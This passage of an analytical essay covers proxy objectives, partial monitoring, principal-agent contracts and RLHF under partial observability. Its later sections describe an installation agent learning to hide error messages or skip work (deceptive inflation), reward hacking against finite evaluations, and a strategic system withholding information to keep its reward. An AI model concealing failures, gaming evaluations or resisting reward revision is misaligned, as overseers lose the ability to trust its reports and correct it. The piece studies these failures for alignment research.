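| 4.12 | 7 and 4.12 | 5.74 each | 19.37 to 19.74 | A + B up to this point |
| 5 | 7 and 1 | 5 each | 18 to 20 | Depends on the split |
| 6 | 5.29 and 0 | 3.74 each | 17.29 to 19.48 | C + D |

Two of the conclusions hold however the agent has split the losses. When A and B are below 4.12, both hidden attributes must be higher than A and B, so A and B are the most sensitive and the original proxy is right. When A and B are above 5.77, both hidden attributes must be lower, so the overseer should switch to C + D. Her inability to see the hidden attributes matters only between those two levels, which is where the best feasible state lies.

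She could therefore stop at 4.12. Utility would then be at least 19.37, which is at most 0.63 below the best possible, and no other stopping point on this path has a better worst case. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes the same kind of rule for a related problem, in which feedback leaves several objectives equally plausible. Lazzati and Metelli choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss and use the size of that loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is. They note that even this loss may be too large to accept. In the feed, the unknown is a state instead of an objective, and a loss of 0.63 out of 20 is probably tolerable.

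But to do without seeing C and D, the overseer has to know that the limit is 100 and has the form of a sum of squares, that C and D both began at 7, and that the agent wastes nothing. Knowing the size and form of the limit is already a lot to ask for a quantity like users' attention. If the agent is not efficient, C and D could both be 0 when A and B each reach 4.12, for a utility of 8.25, and her readings would look the same.

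### An estimate fitted before the agent starts

The overseer might try to estimate D from A using past data. Suppose that before the agent started, the platform surveyed its users in a quiet week, when ad revenue was 0.6 and well-being was 6.8, and in a busy week, when ad revenue was 1 and well-being was 7. The line through these points is D = 6.5 + 0.5A. When A reaches 5, the line gives a well-being of 9. The true level is between 1 and 7, and 9 isn't feasible with A and B at 5.

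In the survey data, ad watching and company rose together because both increased when more people were around. Once the agent is running, A rises because the agent takes resource away from D (or from C). The old line predicts that D rises with A, but D is falling, and the error grows the longer the agent runs. Surveying more weeks from the earlier period would only give a more precise estimate of a relationship that no longer holds.

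The overseer could collect new data while the agent is running, but then someone would have to measure D, and she would no longer be estimating it from A alone. A curve relating D to A in one run may also not fit the next. When A reaches 5, D is still 7 if the agent raised A by lowering C, but 1 if it did so by lowering D.

### Readings that arrive late

The overseer may also observe every attribute but receive the readings late. Proposition 4 accounts only for the distance εδ that the feed can move between observations, where ε is the agent's top speed. If her readings are also τ old when they arrive, the feed may have moved a further ετ before she chooses a proxy. She therefore needs the same ranking of sensitivities to hold for every state within ε(δ + τ) of the one she read. Observing more often reduces δ but not τ. Suppose that A and B each rise by 0.5 a month, that C and D fall at the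 same rate, and that the readings are four months old. When she reads (5, 5, 5, 5) and sends OFF, the feed is already at (7, 7, 1, 1), and utility is back at its starting value of 16. With a delay of one month, utility would be 19.89.

The overseer may be able to allow for the delay, for example by sending OFF when the values in the four-month-old report are (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40). This works only if the agent keeps dividing the losses as it did before. Late readings of the omitted attributes are of limited use, even alongside current readings of A and B. Suppose A and B are now at 5, and a report from when they were at 3 gives C as 7 and D as 5.74. Neither C nor D can have risen since, so D is now between 1 and 5.74, whereas without the report it could have been between 1 and 7. The right answer could still be either to add D or to stop.

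### Partial monitoring

The overseer may hope to learn from experience which guess tends to be right. Partial monitoring, a part of learning theory, studies when this is possible for someone who never observes her own losses. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) sets out the standard version in full. In each of many rounds, a learner chooses an action and the environment chooses an outcome. One table gives her loss for every pair of action and outcome, and another gives the signal she receives. She knows both tables, but in each round she sees only the signal. Her regret is her total loss minus the total loss of the best single action, chosen with hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, her average loss approaches that of the best action. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, she may never improve.

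To turn the feed into such a game, suppose that every month the overseer receives a new feed with A and B at 5 and the hidden attributes C and D at 7 and 1, in either order. Suppose she adds one of them to the proxy and the agent spends whatever it frees on that attribute, so A and B stay at 5. The right choice brings utility to 19.74, as before. The wrong one raises the attribute already at 7 to 7.07 and lowers the other to 0, for a utility of 17.07. The table shows her loss relative to the right choice.

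| | D has fallen | C has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Add D | 0 | 2.67 |
| Add C | 2.67 | 0 |

The signal is the same in all four cells. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the same game, with losses of 0 and 1, as an example of a hopeless game.

Regret grows in proportion to time because her signals never vary. Let p be the average share of months in which she adds D. Since her signals are always the same, p is the same whichever attribute has fallen. If D has fallen every month, she loses 2.67(1 − p) a month on average, and if C has fallen every month, she loses 2.67p. These add up to 2.67, so one of them is at least 1.33. The best single action would have lost nothing, so in the worse case her regret is at least 133 over 100 months and 1,330 over 1,000 months.

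#### Global observability

The general condition for avoiding this is global observability. To decide between two actions, the learner needs to estimate only the difference between their losses. A game is globally observable if, for any two actions, she can estimate this difference from the signals. More exactly, there must be a way to assign a number to each pair of action and signal so that, for every outcome, the numbers for the signals it would produce under each action add up to the difference in loss. *Partial monitoring* states this condition in terms of matrices, while *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) states it as above and calls the assignment a witness function. In the monthly game, every outcome produces the same signals and therefore the same sum, but the loss difference is −2.67 if D has fallen and +2.67 if C has, so no assignment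 can fit both.

Bartók and colleagues give a hopeless game with six outcomes. The first action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in them, and the second loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The signal identifies each of the first four outcomes but is the same for outcomes 5 and 6. The learner can tell that the second action is better in both of these, but not by how much. Suppose that in every seven rounds, outcome 2 occurs four times and the shared signal occurs three times. If the outcome behind that signal is always 5, the first action loses 23 in total and the second loses 26. If it is always 6, the totals are 26 and 23. The learner can't tell which action is better overall because she can't distinguish outcome 5 from outcome 6.

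The same construction works whenever global observability fails. Some shift in the outcome frequencies then changes the difference between two actions' losses but leaves the frequency of every signal unchanged, whatever the learner plays. Starting from a point where the two actions are equally good, shifting one way makes the first better, and shifting the other way makes the second better. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) explain in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that a hopeless game always contains several actions that could each be the best and that the learner cannot tell apart.

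#### Local observability and the price of looking

Some globally observable games are still hard to learn, because the informative actions are bad ones. Suppose the overseer can also pause the feed for a month and survey its users. The survey reveals which attribute has fallen, but too late for that month, so utility stays at 18 and she loses 1.74 compared with the right choice. The game is now globally observable, which can be shown by assigning −2.67 to the survey result "D has fallen", +2.67 to "C has fallen", and 0 to everything else. But she would never choose the survey for its immediate utility, because guessing loses only 1.33 a month on average even when the two outcomes are equally common.

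If she surveys in m months out of n, the surveys add regret proportional to m. Her estimate of how often D has fallen is typically off by about 1/√m, and that error can add about n/√m more regret over the remaining months. Total regret is smallest when m is about n^(2/3), and it then also grows as n^(2/3).

Local observability is the condition under which she can do better. Two actions are neighbours if they tie for best at some outcome frequencies and a small change in those frequencies can make either one the only best action. With more than two outcomes, the frequencies at which they tie must also form a full boundary between the regions where each is best. A game is locally observable if she can estimate the loss difference between any two neighbours from their own signals and those of any other action that ties with them along the whole boundary. She can then get the information she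 needs from actions that are nearly the best. If the survey cost her 1 a month instead of 1.74, it would be the best choice when the outcomes are about equally common, and the game would be locally observable. Similarly, in Lattimore and Szepesvári's simplified spam filter, misclassifying a message incurs a loss of 1, and answering "don't know" incurs a loss of c and reveals the truth. The game is locally observable if c is at most 1/2, and only globally observable if it is higher.

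Bartók and colleagues prove that there are only four classes. The last column ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Growth of regret over n rounds | For n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √n | 100 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | n^(2/3) | 464 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | n | 10,000 |

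Their theorem for adversarially chosen outcomes left out games with duplicate actions or with actions that are sometimes among the best but never the sole best. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification and corrected errors in earlier proofs. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) obtains the same rates for games with infinitely many outcomes. This setting is closer to the feed, where C and D can take any level, but the result requires losses and signals to depend linearly on the hidden outcome.

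In one of their examples, a very faint signal is enough. After each action, the learner sees a weighted average of two quantities, the average loss over all actions and the loss of the action she took, with only a small weight ε on the second. Subtracting the numbers for two actions cancels the average and leaves ε times the difference between their losses. Dividing by ε gives the exact difference, so the game is locally observable however small ε is, although the division also multiplies any noise by 1/ε. A survey in which well-being plays a tiny part could therefore still be worth running for the overseer, while she might learn nothing about which attribute had fallen from a precise measurement of ad revenue.

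She might also get her information without a separate survey. If putting D in the proxy requires the platform to start measuring D, then trying either revision for a month reveals which attribute had fallen, and the monthly game changes from hopeless to easy. Kirschner and colleagues describe a game with only one signal in which the learner still has no regret, because one action is best in every possible outcome. The feed with A and B at 6 is similar, since C + D is the right proxy in every state she can't rule out.

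The classification is not a theorem about revision. Kirschner and colleagues call partial monitoring stateless, meaning that nothing the learner does in one round changes the next, and the monthly game meets this condition only because a new feed arrives each time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the overseer revises the same feed repeatedly and can learn from her own mistakes. Suppose she wrongly adds C to the proxy at (5, 5, 7, 1). Once D has reached 0, the agent can raise A + B + C only by moving resource from C to A and B, so the readings for A and B start to climb from 5 towards 5.77. If C had been the low attribute, the agent that spends on what she added would have held A and B at 5 until C caught up. She could tell from the climb that she had guessed wrong, but only after utility had fallen from 18 to 17.07.

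## Workers and AI agents rewarded on measured tasks only

An employer who cannot watch her staff is in much the same position as an overseer who sees only ad revenue and engagement. Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. The pay contract acts as the proxy, since it rewards some results of the work and leaves out others. Much of this literature is about which contract to write at the start, given what the principal will never see. Less of it covers how to correct the contract later. One solution is to tie less pay to the work she can measure, which she can do without seeing the rest.

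### When an extra signal is worth having

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers a principal who sees a payoff x but not the effort a behind it. The payoff depends partly on luck. A wage that rises with x encourages effort, but it also exposes the agent to the luck, and he wants compensation for that risk. Holmström then lets both parties see a second signal, y. A contract that uses y as well as x can make both better off if and only if y carries information about effort that x does not. More exactly, y is worthless when the joint probability density of the two signals splits into

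f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Effort appears only in h, which does not contain y, so the distribution of y given x does not depend on effort. The principal could therefore use x and a random device to generate a statistically equivalent substitute for y, which makes the pair of signals a garbling of x alone.

In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs, but the machine can also stop because of a part he doesn't control. If the principal can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. A precise signal can also be worthless, as in the example of burglary insurance in Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). If precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take, the insurer learns nothing about precautions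 from the size of the loss, so the householder should pay the same deductible whatever the loss.

Under the 1979 theorem, any free, informative signal has some value, however noisy. The theorem does not quantify that value, and Holmström notes that an informative signal may not help a principal who can use only certain kinds of contract, such as a straight commission. In his model, the principal also knows the agent's preferences and can work out in advance how hard the agent will work. She uses the signal to influence the agent's effort, whereas the overseer also needs it to find out what has happened.

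### Paying less for what can be measured

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an agent with several tasks. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

Suppose the principal can measure task 1 exactly and task 2 not at all. The best commission on task 1 is then

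α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of each task is worth to the principal. C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the agent's costs, is how much of task 2 he drops for each extra unit of task 1. If a little more basic teaching is worth 3, a little more creative teaching is worth 4, and each extra hour of the first displaces half an hour of the second, the commission should be 3 − 2 = 1. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −1, and the principal would do better to discourage basic teaching. If doing more of one kind of teaching makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the commission should be above 3.

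Holmström and Milgrom also describe a home-improvement contractor who is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them between tasks. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to her if he neglects these entirely. On a fixed wage, he divides his hours as she asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to focus only on finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

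An employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the reward for tasks that compete with it, and only the first requires her to measure the task. Holmström and Milgrom find a pattern consistent with this in fast food. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their outlets, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned outlets typically have no explicit incentive pay. Owners and employees also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measurement.

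Strong incentives on a measured task can be costly, as they were for the American bank Wells Fargo. It assessed branch managers daily on sales targets, and some opened accounts for customers without telling them. Holmström reports that these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, that it paid $185 million in penalties, and that the damage to its reputation cost far more.

### Seeing without being able to prove

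A contract may also omit something that both parties can see. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* distinguishes actions that one party cannot observe from actions or states that the parties cannot describe and verify to a third party, such as a court. For example, a hospital manager and a ward nurse may both know that a patient went home too early. If no auditor can confirm this, the bonus formula can't refer to it. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable.

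*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with the case of a designer who cannot turn something she values into a reward that a system can learn from. She can still change the weights on what the proxy includes or switch the agent off, but she has to see the outcome to know what to revise. The overseer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revision model can make these corrections because she sees every attribute, even though she can put only a limited number in the proxy.

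Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also compare planned renegotiation of contracts to planned iteration on rewards. In renegotiation, the parties deliberately leave a contract incomplete and expect to finish it when they know more. Iterating on a reward likewise requires that the new information reach whoever revises it. The two cases differ over consent, since a worker can demand payment for accepting new terms, while developers can in principle overwrite a reward function. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a sufficiently strategic system might withhold information to keep its current reward, and that designers might have to "buy out" such a system.

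A model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get the preferred choice in practice. An overseer who can turn an AI agent off but cannot observe diversity or well-being has mostly formal authority. In the model, a principal can gain by staying uninformed, because an agent who expects no interference has more reason to learn about his work. This gives the feed's overseer little reason to stay uninformed, because her agent would use what it learned to pursue an objective that leaves out half of what she values.

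Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask lesson to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward speed, but it is hard to reward accommodating other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may be best. A weaker reward works on the contractor because he has other reasons to work, but the agent in the content feed responds only to its reward. Halving the proxy A + B halves the score of every state without changing which state scores highest, so the agent ends in the same state. A weaker reward helps only if something besides the reward influences what the agent does.

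### Two tasks and a budget of ten

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint, model such an agent. Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation without achieving what it is supposed to measure. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of the work has N dimensions, and N is at least 2.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, and K is less than N.
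3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort, B, to divide among the dimensions.
5. If the agent can combine T tools, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is a constant above 0 and at most 1.

The principal values each unit of quality on dimension i at w_i. Quality rises with effort, with diminishing returns. The agent divides its effort as if it were maximizing total quality under these effective weights:

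- for a dimension the evaluation covers, λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i
- for any other dimension, (1 − λ)w_i

Here r_i is the reward weight on a covered dimension, and λ, the alignment gap, is a number between 0 and 1. The higher λ is, the more the agent's behaviour depends on the evaluation rather than on the principal's values, which the agent absorbed in training. "As if" means that the formula has to fit the agent's behaviour but need not describe its internal workings.

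Proposition 1 states that the agent never gives an uncovered dimension more effort than the principal's best allocation does, that it gives less whenever both allocations put some effort into every dimension, and that the work is worth less to the principal as a result. The proof uses the ratio of effective to true weights, which is 1 − λ for every uncovered dimension and higher for every covered one. If the agent gave an uncovered dimension more effort than the best allocation does, it would also have to give more to every other dimension, and the total would exceed B. The claim that value is lost fails in one extreme case. If the evaluation covers only one dimension and the best allocation already puts all the effort there, the agent does the same and the loss is zero.

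An agent divides an effort budget of 10 between two equally valued tasks, only one of which is measured. With λ = 0.5 and a reward weight of 1, the effective weights are 1 for the measured task and 0.5 for the other. Because output is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. It therefore spends 8 on the measured task and 2 on the other, while the principal would prefer 5 on each.

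| Reward weight | Effort on measured task | Effort on unmeasured task | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.41 | 0.59 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.5 | 6.92 | 3.08 | 4.39 |
| 0.25 | 6.10 | 3.90 | 4.44 |
| Close to 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

An overseer who sees nothing of the second task can therefore still help by weakening the reward on the first, because every reduction in that reward is an improvement, however far the second task has slipped.

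Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, D_i, which is a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. They argue that designers can compute it before deployment, since they can calculate the sensitivities of a reward model, which is usually differentiable, and ask experts for the true weights. They apply it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If human raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, the reward model will put too much weight on user satisfaction, giving that dimension a high index.

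According to their first corollary, an index above 1 means too much effort and an index below 1 means too little, even on a covered dimension. The table contradicts this. At a reward weight of 0.5, the measured task has an index of 0.75 but gets 6.92 units of effort, more than the 5 it should get. The other task's index is 0.5, so the measured task still gets the larger share. The index is useful for comparing dimensions, but the threshold of 1 is misleading. The index is also the same, 1 − λ, for every uncovered dimension, so designers can't use it to decide which of them to start measuring.

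### What the weaker reward relies on

In this model, weakening the reward does not reduce total effort, because the agent spends all 10 units whatever the reward. Holmström and Milgrom's agents do some work without being paid for results, but the extra work they do falls when that pay is reduced. If removing the reward cut total effort to 9 units, divided equally, the value would be 4.24, the same as with a reward weight of 1. If effort fell below 9, the overseer would do better to keep the reward. To choose well, she needs some idea of how much effort the reward adds.

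The second term in the effective weights also assumes that the agent has absorbed the principal's true values, including her values for what nobody measures. Suppose instead that training left it valuing the measured task at only 0.25 and the unmeasured one at 1. With almost no reward, it would spend 0.59 on the measured task and 9.41 on the unmeasured one. The best reward weight would then be 0.75, which restores the even split. An overseer who assumed that less reward is always better and set the weight below 0.75 would shift too much effort to the unmeasured task.

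Wang and Huang treat the alignment gap as fixed when the reward changes. With equally valued tasks, the division of effort depends on λ and r only through λr/(1 − λ). At a reward weight of 1, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the split from 8 and 2 to 9.90 and 0.10, and the overseer would have to cut the weight to about 0.11 to restore the original split. If more training against the evaluation also raises λ, a lower reward weight may not be enough to offset it. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which requires someone to observe its work when the evaluation is off.

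The tasks may also overlap, so that effort on the measured task improves the other. This can eliminate the distortion, although Wang and Huang, who acknowledge such overlap, say it only reduces it. If each unit of effort on the measured task also does as much for the second task as half a unit spent directly on it, the best allocation puts all 10 units into the measured task, and so does the agent. Similarly, if students learn to reason by practising for the test, weakening their teacher's incentive would gain nothing. The overseer would need to know how much the tasks overlap, which is hard to learn without measuring the second one.

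### Coverage as tools multiply

Proposition 2 applies the fifth axiom to agents that use tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one quality dimension, whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other. The number of dimensions therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers tends to zero. Wang and Huang argue that this is the usual case, because adding a tool takes developers a roughly constant amount of work, while evaluators have to check each new tool against all the existing ones.

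Suppose one in ten pairs of tools interacts and evaluators can cover five dimensions per tool. They could then cover all the dimensions the axiom requires for 10 tools, at most 84% for 100, and at most 10% for 1,000. The result implies little for an agent with a handful of tools. It also depends on the share of interacting pairs staying constant as tools are added. If each tool instead interacts with ten others regardless of the total number, there are six dimensions per tool, and evaluators can cover five-sixths of them at any scale.

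Wang and Huang also conclude that, with enough tools, distortion exceeds that of any system with a fixed share of uncovered dimensions. This requires distortion to rise as coverage falls, which they attribute to Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 only compares the agent's allocation with the best one. In a version of the example with many equally valued tasks, a reward weight of 1 loses 5.1% of the value when the evaluation covers half the tasks, but only 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. With so few measured tasks, the unmeasured ones compete mostly with each other, on equal terms. The conclusion is more plausible if the reward becomes more concentrated as coverage falls. If the covered tasks share a fixed total reward, the loss is 11% at half coverage and 80% at one task in a hundred.

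An evaluator could instead judge the finished work as a whole. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K is 1, but one score can depend on every dimension. If the score in the two-task example were the sum of both outputs, the agent would choose 5 and 5. This requires the evaluator to perceive both outputs well enough for the score to respond to them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a different group, describes evaluation as compression, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. The reward then fails to distinguish different cases, just as feeds that look alike do for the overseer.

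### From gaming the measurements to degrading them

Wang and Huang list cases in which their results do not apply, such as work with only one dimension of quality, or an evaluation that covers everything, as formal verification sometimes can. They acknowledge that the number of dimensions depends on how an analyst divides up quality, and that their single-period model leaves out learning and reputation. They leave experiments to future work, suggesting, for example, giving the same model more and more tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the evaluation ignores.

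Wang and Huang also conjecture that a capable enough agent will go beyond shifting effort towards measured tasks (the Goodhart regime) and start to degrade the measurements (the Campbell regime). Below some threshold budget, the agent puts all its effort into the work, because the first units of effort there are worth the most. Above it, diminishing returns make it worthwhile to spend some effort on producing output that is harder to assess. Near the threshold, a more capable agent might leave the principal worse off, and adding measurements might not help if the agent can degrade them faster than the principal adds them. They do not claim a proof, and have not shown in general that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation rises steadily with the budget.

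The conjecture also needs an assumption that the earlier model doesn't contain, for example that the evaluator keeps giving high scores to work it can no longer judge. Under the effective weights, every covered dimension adds to the agent's objective, so losing coverage can only lower it. In the two-task example, an agent that made its measured task impossible to evaluate would reduce its own objective from 3.54 to 2.24.

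## An installation agent that hides its error messages

Lang and colleagues describe how a reasonable overseer might give high ratings to work she can't assess. Their agent installs software on a user's computer, and she judges it by reading a log of the output. When an installation fails, the agent can suppress the error message, so she has to guess why the log contains nothing about that installation. If her guess is too generous, training on her judgements will produce an agent that hides its failures.

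The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers commonly use. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the developers fit a reward function to their choices, then train the system to earn as much of that reward as possible. Lang and colleagues expect people to judge more and more work they see only in part. When a chatbot searches the web, for example, users rate its answers without opening the pages it read.

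### Fixing an objective by comparison

In the model, a run is a sequence of states. Each state has a reward that measures how good it is for the overseer, and the return of a run, G, is the sum of the rewards along it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and J is the average return it produces. In ordinary RLHF, the overseer sees two complete runs, s and s′, and prefers s with probability

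P(s over s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(s) − G(s′))))

where β is a positive number that measures how consistent she is.

The developers can infer the difference in return between two runs from how often she prefers one to the other. With β = 1, a preference rate of 73% means the returns differ by 1, and 88% means they differ by 2. Repeating this for every pair gives the return of every run, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so enough comparisons determine the agent's objective.

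This result assumes that her error rate measures exactly how much she prefers one run to another. Daniel Filan finds this assumption strange in his interview with Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors (Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*). Emmons agrees that it is generous, and says that the problems the paper describes arise in spite of it.

### Training on appearances

Suppose now that the overseer sees only the log, O(s), that a run produces. She forms a belief about which runs could have produced it, and values it at the average return of those runs, weighted by their probabilities. The apparent return of a run is therefore

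G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum covers all runs s′ and B is her belief. J_obs is the average apparent return under a policy.

She now compares apparent returns, but the developers still use the ordinary method, which assumes she saw the runs themselves. They therefore infer G_obs from her choices, again up to a constant, instead of G. By Proposition 4.1, a policy that maximises J_obs is optimal according to RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons. The agent sees the whole state, so it can learn to prefer whichever action leaves the best-looking log.

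The proposition assumes that a given run always produces the same log. If chance affected the log, the overseer's choice frequencies would average over several possible logs, and the developers could not recover the apparent returns by the same calculation. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a system on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function.

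### A failure that leaves no trace

In the first example, the agent installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 to the overseer. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation succeeds, which happens with probability p, and −5 if it fails. The agent can stop after the drivers, install CUDA with ordinary logging, or install it while sending error messages to /dev/null, which discards them. The overseer dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure is worth r less to her than a logged one.

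If the agent stops or hides a failure, the log shows only the drivers. Let h be the probability that the overseer assigns to a hidden failure when she reads such a log.

| After the drivers | Log entry for CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops | None | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | None | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |

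A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so the choice between the two ways of installing depends on how a failure looks. Hiding looks better when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the overseer must be more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a silent log conceals a failure before training stops favouring concealment. This threshold falls as her dislike of concealment grows, to 50% for r = 5 and 10% for r = 45. It doesn't depend on p.

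The next table gives the average returns for r = 1 and two values each of p and h.

| Action after the drivers | True, p = 0.5 | Apparent, h = 0.5 | Apparent, h = 0.9 | True, p = 0.1 | Apparent, h = 0.5 | Apparent, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

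When half of all installations succeed, installing openly is best. But an overseer who thinks hidden failures account for half of the silent logs will train the agent to hide errors, while one who thinks they account for 90% will train it to install openly.

When p is below 1/3, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but it won't learn to do so at any value of h. Hiding errors produces the same log as stopping if the installation fails, and a visible success if it doesn't, so it always looks better than stopping. The suspicious overseer at least gets an agent that doesn't conceal anything, but it attempts installations that fail nine times out of ten, because a visible failure (−4) looks better to her than a silent log (−4.4).

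### Two errors and a theorem

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a run as the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same with the two returns exchanged. A hidden failure with h = 0.5 and r = 1 has a true return of −5 but an apparent return of −2, so its overestimation error is 3. When p = 0.5, this happens in half the runs, so the policy's average overestimation error is 1.5.

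They use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which is usually the one that is truly best:

- A policy exhibits deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better, meaning that its J_obs is higher.
- A policy exhibits overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and is also truly worse, meaning that its J is lower.

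Emmons illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because it makes the house look cleaner than it is. If he instead carries his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents notice him working, he takes longer and disturbs them while they watch television, which is overjustification.

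Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions or to what it knows about the overseer's mind. Emmons says the definitions deliberately cover an agent that finds a misleading behaviour by trial and error.

Theorem 4.5 assumes, like Proposition 4.1, that a given run always produces the same log. If π* is a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best, and π_obs is a policy that looks best but isn't, then π_obs exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

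The proof is short. At least one of the two errors is zero in any run, so their difference equals the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over runs gives, for any policy π,

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

where E⁺ and E⁻ are the average overestimation and underestimation errors. The right-hand side is larger for π_obs than for π*, because π_obs looks better and is truly worse. The left-hand side must be larger too, so π_obs has a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ makes it a case of deceptive inflation, since π_obs also looks better, and a lower E⁻ makes it a case of overjustification, since π_obs is also worse. (The last step in the appendix prints the inequality between the true values of the two policies the wrong way round, but the argument is sound.)

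This algebra works for any reference policy that is truly better than the trained policy but looks worse, even if the reference is not the best policy. Emmons tells Filan that he and his co-authors considered letting readers choose the reference, but thought it too easy to choose a bad one. He also believes the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference, which is consistent with the algebra, because an arbitrary policy may be worse than the trained one.

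The definitions don't always match the ordinary meaning of their names. Suppose four actions, a, b, c and d, are worth 10, −100, 5 and 4. Actions a and b leave the same log, and so do c and d. An overseer who thinks both explanations of any log equally likely values the first log at −45 and the second at 4.5. If attempting d occasionally results in b, the trained agent chooses c. This counts as overjustification because c is worse than a, and the overseer underestimates c by only 0.5 but a by 55. But the agent has only avoided a log that a disaster would also produce, and has made no special effort to inform her.

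In a similar example from Lang and colleagues, RLHF selects the truly best action even though the overseer overestimates it. An overestimate therefore does not prove that the agent chose badly, and an agent that the overseer underestimates may still have passed over a better action.

### Filling the log

The second example reverses the problem, because a success doesn't appear in the log unless the agent chooses to reveal it. After installing Python, the agent may install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors. A "verbose" option adds a detailed account that proves the installation worked but annoys the overseer. Counting only what happens after Python is installed, a success with the default log is worth 5 to her, a success with a verbose log 5 − r, a failure −1, and skipping NumPy 0.

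A log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean that the installation succeeded quietly or that the agent never attempted it. If the human assigns probability q to success, she values such a log at 5q. The table gives average returns for p = 0.5 and r = 1.

| Action after Python | True return | Apparent, q = 0.1 | Apparent, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
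| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Verbose logging looks better than skipping when

q < (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

which is 0.3 here. Below this threshold, the agent learns to fill the log, and the overseer loses 0.5 a run compared with a quiet installation. This is overjustification. Above it, the agent learns to skip the work and let her assume that it succeeded, which is deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because her underestimation error falls from 0.25 to 0 and the result is worse, even though the agent has disclosed nothing.

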